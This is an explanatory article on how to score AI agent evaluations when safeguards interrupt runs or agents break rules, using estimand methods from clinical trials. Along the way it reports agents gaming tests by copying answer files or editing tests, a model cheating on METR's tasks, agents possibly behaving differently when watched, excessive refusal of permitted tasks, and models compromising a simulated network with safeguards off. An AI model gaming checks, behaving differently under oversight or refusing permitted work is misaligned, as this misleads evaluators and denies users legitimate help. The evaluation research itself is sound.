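| No violations, but stops count as failures | 50 + 10*q* | 40 + 30*q* | A if *q* is below 1/2 |
| No stops, but violations count as failures | 50 + 10*q* | 40 + 20*q* | A, with a tie at *q* = 1 |
| No stops, and successes with a violation count | 58 + 10*q* | 65 + 20*q* | B |

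In the last row, *q* is the probability of success by any means. B leads there for every common value of *q*, but it can at most tie if violations count as failures. An evaluator who promises a score "without the safeguard" therefore still has to say how violations count.

Removing one kind of event can also change how often the other occurs. With the safeguard off, some of B's 20 stopped runs might have gone on to break a rule. In *Dealing with multiple intercurrent events using hypothetical and treatment policy strategies simultaneously*, Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett (2025) study trials in which analysts estimate what would have happened without one event and accept the other as it happens. They show that several causal definitions fit this description and that each affects estimation differently. For agents, the evaluator should specify whether the violations are those that occur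 with the safeguard on or those that would occur with it off.

### Estimating the missing outcomes from the logs

An evaluator who has only the logs can estimate the missing outcomes from similar uninterrupted runs. In a hypothetical example, an agent does 50 runs on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones, and a filter stops 5 of the easy runs and 25 of the hard ones. Of the runs that finish, 36 of 45 easy ones succeed (80%), and 5 of 25 hard ones do (20%). If the stopped runs had finished and succeeded at the same rates, they would have added 4 easy successes and 5 hard ones, for an overall success rate of 50 out of 100, or 50%. The success rate among finished runs alone is higher, at 41 out of 70, or 59%, because most of the stopped runs are hard.

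Weighting gives the same answer. The filter stopped half of the hard runs, so each finished hard run counts twice, once for itself and once for a stopped run. Each finished easy run counts 50/45 times. The weighted number of successes is then 40 + 10 = 50.

Olarte Parra and colleagues describe general versions of both methods, which can use information recorded during a trial as well as at the start. They list three conditions for these methods to work. Applied to agents, they are:

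- **Consistency.** A run that nobody interrupted must have ended as it would have if interruption had been impossible. *The role of post intercurrent event data* (2025) states the same condition for patients who did not have the event.
- **Exchangeability.** Among runs with the same recorded history, the interrupted ones must have had the same prospects as the others.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of run must have some chance of finishing without an interruption.

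Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend with ordinary logs. If the filter mostly stopped hard runs that were already going wrong, 20% is too high for those runs and the true score is below 50%. It helps to record more about each run, such as earlier errors and how many tests were passing, but an evaluator can't check from the same logs that nothing important is missing. It is usually better to collect runs in which the filter doesn't intervene.

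### Running the test with safeguards off

The simplest way to find out what an agent can do without a safeguard is to turn the safeguard off. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models attacked a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards disabled. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network follows many standard defensive practices. UK AISI planted weaknesses in its earlier test networks but not in this one.

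GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at costs of $168 and $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, so that run counts as missing data. Even if it had failed, the model's success rate would still have been 92%.

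These results are strong evidence about ability, but under particular conditions:

- UK AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards, but the network kept its automated security controls.
- No security team watched the network or responded to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials.
- The models had no internet access.
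- The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The test therefore does not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a network with active defenders. The median attack lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team time to notice it, but the models might have worked more quietly if they had expected a security team to be watching. UK AISI noted the same limitation in its earlier networks, which lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

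The results don't describe the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra either. UK AISI tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity help. A smaller group of approved security users can get a version that refuses less but is still monitored. The safeguards-off score is probably closer to the performance those users get than to what the public gets.

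The score may also understate what the model can do. Thesis9 reports that UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Switching off the safeguards removes one reason for a low score, but a failure can still be due to the budget or the prompting.

In tests covered in TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the closed US models ran with their system-level safeguards disabled, although their public versions have them enabled. This is a reasonable way to compare ability, but it is less informative about which model would be more useful to an ordinary person with bad intentions, who would face the safeguards on the closed models.

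### Repairing the task and running it again

When a flaw in the task caused the event, the evaluator can fix the flaw and repeat the runs. UK AISI plans something similar after the setup error. The next version of its network will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start with a foothold inside it. The models' 23 successes so far are closer to the second case, and the new version should show how much harder it is to break in from outside.

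Repeating only the runs in which an agent cheated inflates its score, because the agent gets a second attempt whenever it cheats. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 40 of 100 runs. In the other 60, it gets stuck, finds a file with the answers and copies them. If the evaluator removes the file and repeats only those 60 runs, about 24 of them (40%) succeed, and the score rises to 64%. If the evaluator repeats all 100 runs, the score is about 40%, which is the agent's success rate without the file.

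So evaluators should repeat every run on a repaired task, for every agent they compare. Or, if the harness saves snapshots, they can restore the environment and the transcript to the moment before the agent opened the file, remove the file, and let the agent continue. By doing this several times, they can estimate *q* for that run. In the example, nearly all the continuations would fail, because the agent was already stuck. According to Sawarni and colleagues, other researchers already use replays and targeted reruns to diagnose why agents fail.

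A repair can also change what the task measures. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking up a published solution, but also removes the documentation that programmers normally consult. The new score may be lower for either reason.

### Flipping a coin at each decision

Switching a safeguard off for the whole run shows its total effect but not which interventions matter. Sawarni and colleagues instead randomise interventions within runs, adapting a design from health research called the micro-randomised trial. They specify in advance which decisions are eligible for randomisation, such as every tool call the agent proposes. At each one, the harness records the proposal and everything that has happened so far, then flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, a reviewer checks the call before it runs; otherwise, the call runs directly. The agent continues either way, and the evaluator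 scores the final outcome.

For any given history, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions therefore differ only by chance, unlike the blocked and unblocked runs in ordinary logs.

Let *H*ₜ be the recorded history at decision *t*, and let *Y*ₜ(1; π) and *Y*ₜ(0; π) be the final outcomes with and without a review at that decision if reviews afterwards follow policy π. Sawarni and colleagues call the expected difference a blip:

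*b*(*h*; π) = E[*Y*ₜ(1; π) − *Y*ₜ(0; π) | *H*ₜ = *h*].

The method averages blips over groups of similar decisions, such as all proposals to cancel an order. It estimates these averages twice, once with the coin flips continuing after the current decision and once with no reviews after it.

The estimated effect of a review can depend heavily on whether later calls may also be reviewed. Suppose an agent picks the wrong customer account, and a review of either this call or the next would correct the mistake. The run succeeds if the mistake is corrected and fails otherwise. With no later reviews, a review now raises the chance of success from 0 to 100%. If the coin flips continue, the next call has a 50% chance of being reviewed anyway, so a review now adds only 50 percentage points. An estimate of a review's effect is therefore incomplete unless it states how later reviews are decided.

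The third quantity is the gain from a whole policy, such as reviewing every proposed cancellation and nothing else. If π_G is the policy of reviewing every decision in group *G* and π₀ is the policy of never reviewing, the gain is

Δ(*G*) = *V*(π_G) − *V*(π₀).

An evaluator generally can't estimate how a run would have gone without any reviews by adding up the effect of each review, because an early review changes what the agent does next, including how many cancellations it later proposes.

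### The score with no reviews at all

When the runs come from an experiment with reviews, *V*(π₀) is a hypothetical estimand. It is the average outcome the agent would have had if nobody had ever stepped in, which can be observed directly in few runs. If a run has ten eligible calls, the coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of leaving all ten unreviewed, so an evaluator would expect only about two of 2,280 such runs to have no review.

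Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate it by subtracting the effect of each review that took place:

*V*(π₀) = E[*Y* − Σ *A*ₜ *b*(*H*ₜ; π₀)],

where *A*ₜ is 1 if the coin assigned a review at decision *t* and 0 if it did not. For example, suppose a successful run had two reviews with estimated effects of 0.10 and 0.05. It contributes 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 to the average. The figure does not mean that this particular run had an 85% chance of succeeding alone, because the correction is valid only on average over runs.

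For a policy that reviews selected calls, the analyst also adds the effect of each review that the policy requires but that was not assigned by the coin flip.

### Assumptions and estimators

Like the analysis of ordinary logs, the design requires consistency, exchangeability and positivity, but here the coin flip guarantees exchangeability. It also gives every eligible decision a 50% chance of either assignment, so positivity holds at each decision, although few runs may follow a given policy all the way through. The design also assumes that runs don't affect one another, which could be false if, for example, agents shared a database that nobody reset.

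If the coin flips continue after the current decision, these assumptions are enough. An analyst could compare the average outcomes after reviewed and unreviewed decisions in a group. Sawarni and colleagues use a more precise version called augmented inverse probability weighting. A machine-learning model predicts the final outcome from the history, once assuming a review and once assuming none. The analyst then uses the model's errors on the actual outcomes to correct the difference between the two predictions. The model never trains on the run whose outcome it predicts. Since the analyst knows the coin's probability, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

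Estimates for other continuations and for whole policies need a further assumption. Sawarni and colleagues use structural nested mean models, which assume that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of chosen features of the history, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call failed. The analysis removes the estimated effects of later interventions from the final outcome, then estimates the effect of the current one. In the customer-service experiment, the estimation can work backwards from the last phase of the run to the first. If the chosen features miss something important about when reviews help, the estimates may be biased and the confidence intervals too narrow.

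### Reviewing customer-service calls

In the τ-bench Retail experiment, Sawarni and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each of 114 original tasks and 114 variants, for a total of 2,280 runs per agent. The agents were GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer was a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, which could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

Reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls raised task success, both for calls that read the database and for calls that changed it. Reviews helped when the agent was identifying customers, looking up order details, cancelling orders or changing items. For catalogue searches and payment changes, the 95% confidence intervals included zero. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls had an average effect close to zero, but reviewing requests for account details helped.

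They then tested nine policies for GPT-5 nano, each reviewing one family of calls. All nine had a positive estimated gain over never reviewing. To check these estimates, they ran each policy directly 456 times. The direct estimates were also positive for all nine, and eight fell within the confidence interval from the randomised data. This is encouraging evidence for the model's assumptions on this benchmark. The method can also save money, since testing the nine policies directly took 4,104 runs, not counting those for the policy of never reviewing.

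GPT-6 Luna could write better calls as well as block bad ones, so the gains can't be attributed to blocking alone. A company whose reviewer is cheaper or can only block calls might gain much less.

### Phone tools and pressure to cheat

ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which an agent operates a simulated phone, has 33 tools. Sawarni and colleagues collected 3,096 runs for each of the same two agents and estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of decisions. The benchmark gives partial credit, so the effects are in score points. In the ImpossibleBench experiment, the same coin flip determined which note the agent, Qwen3.5 Flash, received after a failed submission. One note was neutral, and the other encouraged the agent to edit the tests, which its instructions prohibited. The effects in this experiment are in percentage points across 1,218 analysed runs, and a positive effect means more detected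 violations.

| Decision | Effect when coin flips continue | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (GPT-5 nano): review of any time or calculation call | +1.8 | −0.2 to 3.8 |
| ToolSandbox (GPT-5 nano): review of calls that build a timestamp | +6.9 | 1.2 to 12.6 |
| ImpossibleBench: hostile note after the first failed attempt | +3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| ImpossibleBench: hostile note after the fifth failed attempt | +9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
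| ImpossibleBench: hostile note when fewer than half the tests pass | +0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| ImpossibleBench: hostile note when at least 80% (but not all) pass | +5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

The ToolSandbox results suggest that reviewing only the calls that build timestamps could bring more benefit per review than reviewing all calculations. But with 49 groups, two or three intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming promising targets in a separate experiment.

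On ImpossibleBench, the agent seems easier to push into cheating when it is nearly finished or nearly out of attempts. The intervals for the first and fifth attempts overlap, so the evidence for a growing effect is weaker than the point estimates suggest. The result gives evaluators another reason to doubt that runs with violations resemble those without.

The experiments used relatively small models on benchmarks that leading models may have largely solved, and Sawarni and colleagues call for tests on harder tasks. Their random assignment also can't fill in every missing outcome, because an evaluator can randomise whether a reviewer acts or whether a loophole is open, but not whether the agent chooses to cheat.

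The evaluator could extend the same design to stops. Whenever the safeguard was about to end a run in an isolated test environment, the evaluator could flip a coin to determine whether the run ended or continued. With B's 20 stops, about ten runs would continue. If four of them succeeded, the estimate of *q* for stopped runs would be 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.15. That is too imprecise to tell whether *q* is above one third, so the evaluator would need many more runs. The evaluator would also have to specify what happens if the same run triggers the safeguard again.

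### When the agent reacts to the safeguard's absence

An agent might behave differently if it can tell that a safeguard is off. When it expects a reviewer to catch its mistakes, it may propose riskier commands, or it may act more carefully because it is being supervised. If its behavior does change, runs in which the safeguard was on but never acted are not a reliable guide to runs without it, and the consistency condition fails.

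Even with perfectly randomised reviews, the estimate of *V*(π₀) could be wrong, because an agent that notices frequent reviews may behave differently throughout the experiment, including at the calls that nobody reviews. The best check is to run some tasks with no reviews and compare the result with the estimate. Evaluators should also keep the instructions the same in both conditions unless they want to measure how the agent responds to being told about the safeguard.

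Some safeguards are difficult to separate from the agent. An operator can disconnect a filter, but removing refusals that a model learned in training may require a different version of the model. That version could differ in other ways too, so its score only approximates what the original model would score without its safeguards.

### When no comparable run exists

When a fixed rule triggers the intervention, an evaluator may have no uninterrupted runs to compare with the interrupted ones. If a filter blocks every command that deletes a file, the logs contain no run in which the agent deleted one. A statistical model will still produce an estimate of how the agent would have done without the filter on tasks that need a deletion, but only by extrapolating from tasks that don't.

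*Weakening assumptions in the evaluation of treatment effects in longitudinal randomized trials* (Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2025) describes the same difficulty in medicine. When a protocol dictates when patients must receive rescue treatment, there may be almost no comparable patients who went without it, so the hypothetical effect becomes difficult or impossible to estimate. The paper proposes comparing pairs of patients at the last time when neither has had an event. This avoids extrapolation, but it answers a different question and can leave some selection bias.

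Agent evaluators can take an easier approach by switching the rule off in an isolated environment or randomising whether it applies. If they can do neither, the bounds reflect the uncertainty better than a precise estimate from a model.

### When nobody will meet the scenario

Fleming and colleagues' objection to imaginary worlds applies much more to some scenarios than to others. Closing a loophole often makes a test more realistic, because a programmer's own files seldom include the answers to the task. A score with safeguards off helps people plan for those safeguards failing. But a score for agent B that assumes it never chooses to break a rule describes an agent nobody can use, since the real B broke a rule in 25 of its 65 successes.

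*Single-World Intervention Graphs for Defining, Identifying, and Communicating Estimands in Clinical Trials* makes a similar distinction. A world in which patients do not take rescue medication may be plausible, but one in which an active drug has no side effects is less plausible.

Qu and Lipkovich disagree with Fleming and colleagues about the general rule. They think trials should handle most intercurrent events with hypothetical strategies. One of their reasons is that the treatment-policy strategy is less realistic than it appears, because doctors in a trial usually see patients more often and follow them more closely than doctors in ordinary practice do.

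Agent tests can have the same weakness, but not every hypothetical score is useful. A company that will always run B with a filter gains little from knowing how B would do without one, unless it is deciding whether to change the filter.

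## Scoring only part of a run or only some runs

An evaluator can avoid estimating what would have happened without an intervention or violation by scoring only what the agent did before it or in runs without one. The evaluator can drop the affected runs, grade each run up to the event, or compare two agents only on tasks where neither agent would cause such an event. These scores use observed outcomes, but they still depend on assumptions about whatever the evaluator left out.

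### Discarding runs with an event

Discarding a run removes it from both the numerator and the denominator of the success rate. Agent A succeeded in 50 of its 80 runs without a stop or a violation, so it scores 62.5%. Agent B succeeded in 40 of its 50 such runs, so it scores 80%. B now leads by 17.5 points, although it trailed by ten when stops and violations counted as failures.

Some drug trials use a similar method and analyse only the patients who followed the treatment plan. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, warn against confusing the effect among those patients with the effect if everybody had followed the plan. Analysing only those patients may also give a biased result, for example when frail patients soon stop taking the drug, as Fleming and colleagues describe.

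The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of runs with an event and *r* the success rate among the rest. As before, let *q* be the probability that a run with an event would have ended in a clean success without it. The hypothetical score is

*H* = (1 − *p*)*r* + *pq*,

and discarding gives *r*. The difference between them is

*r* − *H* = *p*(*r* − *q*).

If any runs had an event, this is zero only when *q* = *r*, that is, when the interrupted runs would have succeeded as often as the clean ones. If *q* is 20% for both agents, discarding overstates A's score by 8.5 points and B's by 30, and A should lead 54% to 50%.

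If an agent cheats when it gets stuck on hard tasks, the discarded runs are unlikely to have had the same chance of success as the runs that are kept, and getting caught can raise the agent's score. Suppose an agent makes 50 runs on easy tasks and solves 40, then makes 50 runs on hard tasks and solves 10. Its success rate is 50%. A second agent has the same ability but cheats whenever it gets stuck on a hard task. If the evaluator catches and discards all 40 of these runs, the second agent has 50 successes in 60 runs, or 83%. If it also cheated whenever it got stuck on an easy task, and the evaluator discarded those runs too, it would score 100%.

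Discarding runs can also leave some tasks with no data. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, this happened to several informative long tasks, which left METR with a very uncertain time horizon estimate of 71 hours.

Von Felten, Vanetta and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs*, studied the same problem using a trial of a drug for brain injury in very premature babies. Of 121 babies, 19 died before the age of two, when doctors would have tested their cognitive development. An analysis of the survivors is unbiased only if death is unrelated to both the treatment and the babies' characteristics. Von Felten and colleagues argue that otherwise the result usually doesn't answer any clear clinical question.

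### When an evaluator can leave a run out

Exclusion is easier to defend when the measurement failed and the agent didn't cause the failure. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) applies a rule of this kind. Its benchmark has 1,000 families of four related tasks. In each family, one task looks risky but is permitted, and another looks routine but is forbidden. Model judges score the record of each run from 0 to 3.

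Yang and colleagues remove a run from the affected metric if its record is missing or if the judge returns an error or an unreadable score. They separately record coverage, the share of runs with a valid score, so a reader can see how much the exclusions might matter. At 98% coverage, for example, the missing scores could change a success rate by at most two percentage points.

An agent that declines a permitted task or stops halfway has failed that task, so its run stays in the score. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted tasks. The benchmark is designed partly to find such excessive caution, and treating refusals as missing data would have hidden it.

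The rule still needs some care because a judge may fail more often on long or strange transcripts, which are unlikely to be typical runs, and an agent that crashes its environment may leave no transcript at all. Yang and colleagues also compare paired tasks within a family only when both have valid scores, so the set of families can differ between agents, though this hardly matters when coverage is high.

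Failures unrelated to the agent's behaviour can still affect harder tasks more often, because they can take longer. If a server has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, an outage will destroy about 1% of one-hour runs and 33% of 40-hour runs. Dropping the lost runs leaves too many short tasks in the average. The evaluator can instead repeat the lost runs, or calculate a success rate for each task before averaging over tasks.

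Lu, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects with competing intercurrent events in randomized controlled trials*, make a similar adjustment in a lupus trial, where 429 of 1,535 patients had an intercurrent event before the final measurement. They count patients as failures if they stopped because of side effects or because the drug didn't work. For patients who moved away, they estimate the outcome if the patient had stayed, assuming that moving was unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same recorded characteristics. If a patient gave no clear reason for leaving, they assume the reason was related to the treatment.

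They also point out that a patient who moves away in week 10 might have had a side effect in week 20. Similarly, a run that an outage ends early might later have triggered the safeguard, so the evaluator can't assume that it would have finished without doing so.

### Credit for progress before the event

The while-on-treatment strategy keeps the interrupted runs but uses only what happened before the event. ICH's example is a drug that relieves symptoms in terminally ill patients. The drug can be a success if patients had fewer symptoms while alive, even if many died before the trial ended.

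The equivalent for an agent is partial credit. Suppose the safeguard stopped 10 of A's runs and 20 of B's, and that on average A had completed 40% of the task in its stopped runs and B had completed 70%. Clean successes score 1, and clean failures and runs with a violation score 0. With 50 clean successes, A scores 50 + 10 × 0.4 = 54 points out of 100. With 40, B scores 40 + 20 × 0.7 = 54.

The tie is misleading because stopped runs earn partial credit and ordinary failures don't. An agent that gets 70% of the way scores 0.7 if the safeguard stops it there, but 0 if it continues and fails. B gains more from this rule because the safeguard stopped it twice as often as it stopped A. If the ordinary failures had also got halfway on average, giving them partial credit would add 15 points for A's 30 failures and 5 for B's 10, and A would lead by 69 to 59.

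An evaluator who gives partial credit should give it to every run without a violation, and should also decide how to treat progress made before a violation. Progress is hard to measure. A payroll database with 70% of its records moved to a new system may be less useful than one with no records moved, and the last 30% of a task may contain most of the difficulty.

Hernán and colleagues object that the strategy tells the analyst which data to use without defining the effect those data should estimate. When patients leave at different times, the analyst compares a measurement from month 2 with one from month 12. This criticism seems fair for a benchmark in which only the finished product matters. It is weaker for work that is useful even when incomplete. If an agent resolves 40 customer requests before the safeguard stops it, those customers have their answers, and "requests resolved before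 any stop" is a clear quantity. But comparing agents on that quantity mixes how fast they worked with how long they were able to work. ICH therefore advises investigators to report how soon the events occurred alongside the result.

### Time to the first violation

An evaluator can also measure how long an agent works before it first breaks a rule, which is useful for agents that run for hours or days. The evaluator can use hours or tool calls as the unit, although reviews can change how many calls an agent makes.

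Many runs end without a violation. Statisticians call an observation censored if the event of interest might have happened later, unobserved, as when a trial closes or a server fails. A competing event makes the event of interest impossible. In a study of deaths from lung cancer, Fang and Jin treat death from another cause as a competing event. A safeguard stopping the run and the agent finishing the task are also competing events, because the agent can't break a rule after the run ends. But if the safeguard was responding to a real violation, the event of interest has already happened, and the evaluator should count it.

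Let *T* be the time of the first violation and *R* the time at which a competing event ends the run. The cumulative incidence of violations by time *t* is

*F*(*t*) = P(*T* < *t* and *T* < *R*).

*tteICE* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces software for the ICH strategies, classifies cumulative incidence as a while-on-treatment estimand. Fang and Jin think that strategy doesn't apply to times, and put cumulative incidence under a sixth strategy of their own. The analyst calculates the same quantity under either classification.

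Treating stops as ordinary censoring gives a different violation rate from the cumulative incidence. Suppose an agent makes 100 two-hour runs. It breaks a rule in 10 of them during the first hour, and at the end of that hour the safeguard stops 40 others before any violation. In the second hour, the agent breaks a rule in 10 of the remaining 50 runs. The cumulative incidence is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for censored data, multiplies the chances of getting through each hour without a violation. This gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the estimated violation rate is 28%.

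The 20% figure is the agent's rate of rule-breaking with this safeguard. The 28% figure is an estimate of the rate without stops, and it assumes that the stopped runs would have broken rules no more often than those that continued. Discarding stopped runs relies on the same kind of assumption, which is just as doubtful here because a good safeguard stops the runs that are about to go wrong. If all 40 stopped runs would have broken a rule, the rate without stops would be 60%.

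Hernán and colleagues insist that analysts must account for a competing event when they define their question and can't simply adjust for it afterwards. They distinguish a treatment's effect when the competing event can occur from its effect if the event were prevented. An evaluator can likewise score an agent with interruptions included or estimate how it would have scored without them.

The cumulative incidence of violations can make a bad agent look safe. If the safeguard stops an agent within minutes, before it breaks any rule, in 90 of 100 runs, the agent can break a rule in at most the other 10. Deng and colleagues warn that comparisons become hard to interpret when the two groups differ systematically in their risk of the intercurrent event. Publishing the cumulative incidence of stops beside that of violations would at least let readers see whether agents differ in how often they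 are stopped.

### Comparing agents only where neither causes an event

The principal-stratum strategy is meant to compare agents on the same group of tasks. For two agents and one kind of event, each task belongs to one of four groups, or strata, depending on whether the event would occur with each agent.

| | B would not cause the event | B would cause the event |
|---|---|---|
| A would not cause the event | Neither | B only |
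| A would cause the event | A only | Both |

The evaluator compares success rates only on the "neither" tasks. If *S*_A and *S*_B equal 1 when the agent would cause an event and 0 when it would not, the estimand is

E[*Y*_A − *Y*_B | *S*_A = 0, *S*_B = 0].

*Principal Stratum Strategy* (Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues, 2020) describes such a question from a trial of siponimod in patients with multiple sclerosis. The drug slowed the progress of disability and was also known to prevent relapses. Researchers wanted to know whether it would help patients who would have had no relapses on either siponimod or placebo.

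Comparing the relapse-free patients in the two groups doesn't answer this. Some patients on siponimod stayed relapse-free only because of the drug, while those on placebo did so without it, perhaps because their disease was milder. Each patient received only one treatment, so nobody knows who would have been relapse-free on both. According to Bornkamp and colleagues, the comparison is valid only if the treatment doesn't affect who has the event (here, a relapse). An evaluator who discards runs and then compares agents relies on the same assumption.

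Analysts can estimate the effect in the hidden group only by adding assumptions. *Inference for Cumulative Incidences and Treatment Effects in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) uses one that holds if nothing causes both the intercurrent event and the outcome. For agents, task difficulty probably causes both.

### What repeated runs add

Letting both agents attempt the same task resembles a crossover trial, in which some patients receive the other treatment later. Luedtke and Wu (2017), in *Efficient Principally Stratified Treatment Effect Estimation in Crossover Studies*, explain that this design needs much weaker assumptions. The design works only if patients' later response matches the response they would have had at the start. A proper reset makes the equivalent assumption much safer for agents.

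If A and B each attempted the same 100 tasks once, A's 80 clean runs and B's 50 must overlap on 30 to 50 tasks. An evaluator could use the logs to identify these tasks and see which agent did better on them. But either agent might still cause an event on one of these tasks if it attempted the task again.

Qu, Luo and Ruberg (2020) raise this problem for patients in *Implementation of Tripartite Estimands Using Adherence Causal Estimators*. If researchers could repeat a trial many times, different patients would probably stick to their treatment each time, so group membership is partly down to chance. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) traces the problem to an assumption of "Laplacian determinism", that each person's behaviour under each treatment is already fixed. An evaluator can see this assumption fail for agents by running the same task ten times.

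The evaluator can't identify the "neither" group by adding more runs, either. If an agent causes no events in ten runs, its true event rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The group also shrinks as the evaluator collects more data. If each agent has a 5% event rate on every task, about 36% of tasks will show no event after ten runs per agent, but only 0.6% will after fifty.

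A better option is to keep every task and weight it by the estimated probability that neither agent causes an event in a pair of runs. Qu and colleagues use related weights in trials, but they have to predict how each patient would have fared on the other treatment. In a hypothetical example, agents C and D each make 100 runs on an easy task and 100 on a hard one.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
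| Easy task: clean runs | 100 | 100 |
| Easy task: clean successes | 60 | 50 |
| Hard task: clean runs | 80 | 20 |
| Hard task: clean successes | 20 | 10 |
| Score after discarding | 44.4% | 50.0% |
| Score with equal task weights for both agents | 55.2% | 50.0% |

The easy task has a weight of 1 and the hard task has a weight of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so C's score is (0.60 + 0.16 × 0.25) / 1.16, or 55.2%. C leads when both agents are scored on the same mix of tasks. Discarding runs put D ahead because it removed most of D's hard runs from its average.

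But the weights can't correct for differences in luck between runs of the same task. D succeeded in half of its clean runs on the hard task, compared with a quarter for C. D may be better at the task when it follows the rules, or it may cheat whenever it gets stuck, so that its clean runs are mostly the ones that began well. Repeating the task holds its difficulty constant, but an early wrong turn can still cause both the cheating and the failure. Also, no run of C's corresponds to a particular run of D's, so "the runs in which neither would cheat" isn't a well-defined set.

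Statisticians disagree about how useful the principal-stratum strategy is in medicine. Hernán and colleagues think it has no direct use for decision makers, who can't tell which patients belong to the group. Bornkamp and colleagues defend it mainly as a way to understand a drug's effects, often in addition to a trial's main result. Von Felten and colleagues find it useful for the premature babies, because some deaths are unavoidable and most babies would probably survive on either treatment. By that reasoning, the strategy suits agents that rarely cause events better than it suits B, which had an event in half its runs.

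A company choosing between agents would learn more from a group of tasks it can recognise in advance, such as those that need no internet access and so can't trigger a network filter. Alternatively, the evaluator can borrow the run-in period that ICH describes, in which patients try a drug before the trial and only those who tolerate it take part. The evaluator would use a first batch of runs to find tasks that seldom cause events for either agent, then score both agents on new runs of those tasks. Some of the new runs will still have events, so the evaluator needs another strategy for those.

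## How METR's scoring choice changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. All three came from the same runs and differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Agent B's success rate doubled, from 40% to 80%, when the evaluator discarded the affected runs instead of counting them as failures. A time horizon can change by a much larger factor because of how METR converts success rates into hours.

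### From success rates to hours

METR first measures or estimates how long each task takes a person. METR says it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in four hours and another in nine, the task counts as six hours long (the square root of 4 × 9). The professionals know each project about as well as a new hire would, so someone already familiar with it would probably be faster. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

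The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. If *P*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, the curve is

log[*P*(*t*) / (1 − *P*(*t*))] = β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. This happens when *t* = *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and a horizon of 11.3 hours, the agent has a 73% chance of succeeding at a 2.8-hour task and a 27% chance at a 45-hour task.

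The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success on a particular task at its horizon may also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

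### Small changes in success, large changes in hours

If an agent's log-odds of success rise by δ on tasks of every length, its horizon rises from *h* to *h* × 2^(δ/β), where β is the slope. With a slope of 0.5, a one-unit gain in log-odds quadruples the horizon but raises a 50% success rate only to 73%.

Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in 30% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, fails honestly in 30%, and passes by cheating in the other 40%. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them, and 70% if the evaluator counts them as successes. If the log-odds shift by the same amounts at other task lengths and the slope is 0.5, the horizon is 4.9, 16 or 52 hours, respectively. Switching from the first treatment to the last slightly more than doubles the success rate but increases the horizon more than tenfold.

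The effect is larger if the agent cheats mostly on long tasks, because counting those runs as successes also flattens the curve. On a flatter curve, the same gain in log-odds lengthens the horizon more. With a slope of 0.25, a gain of one unit multiplies the horizon by 16. If the agent passes nearly every task, the curve stays above 50% across the whole range of task lengths, and the horizon is an extrapolation.

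METR had few long tasks to use in fitting the curve. The suite METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, and 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

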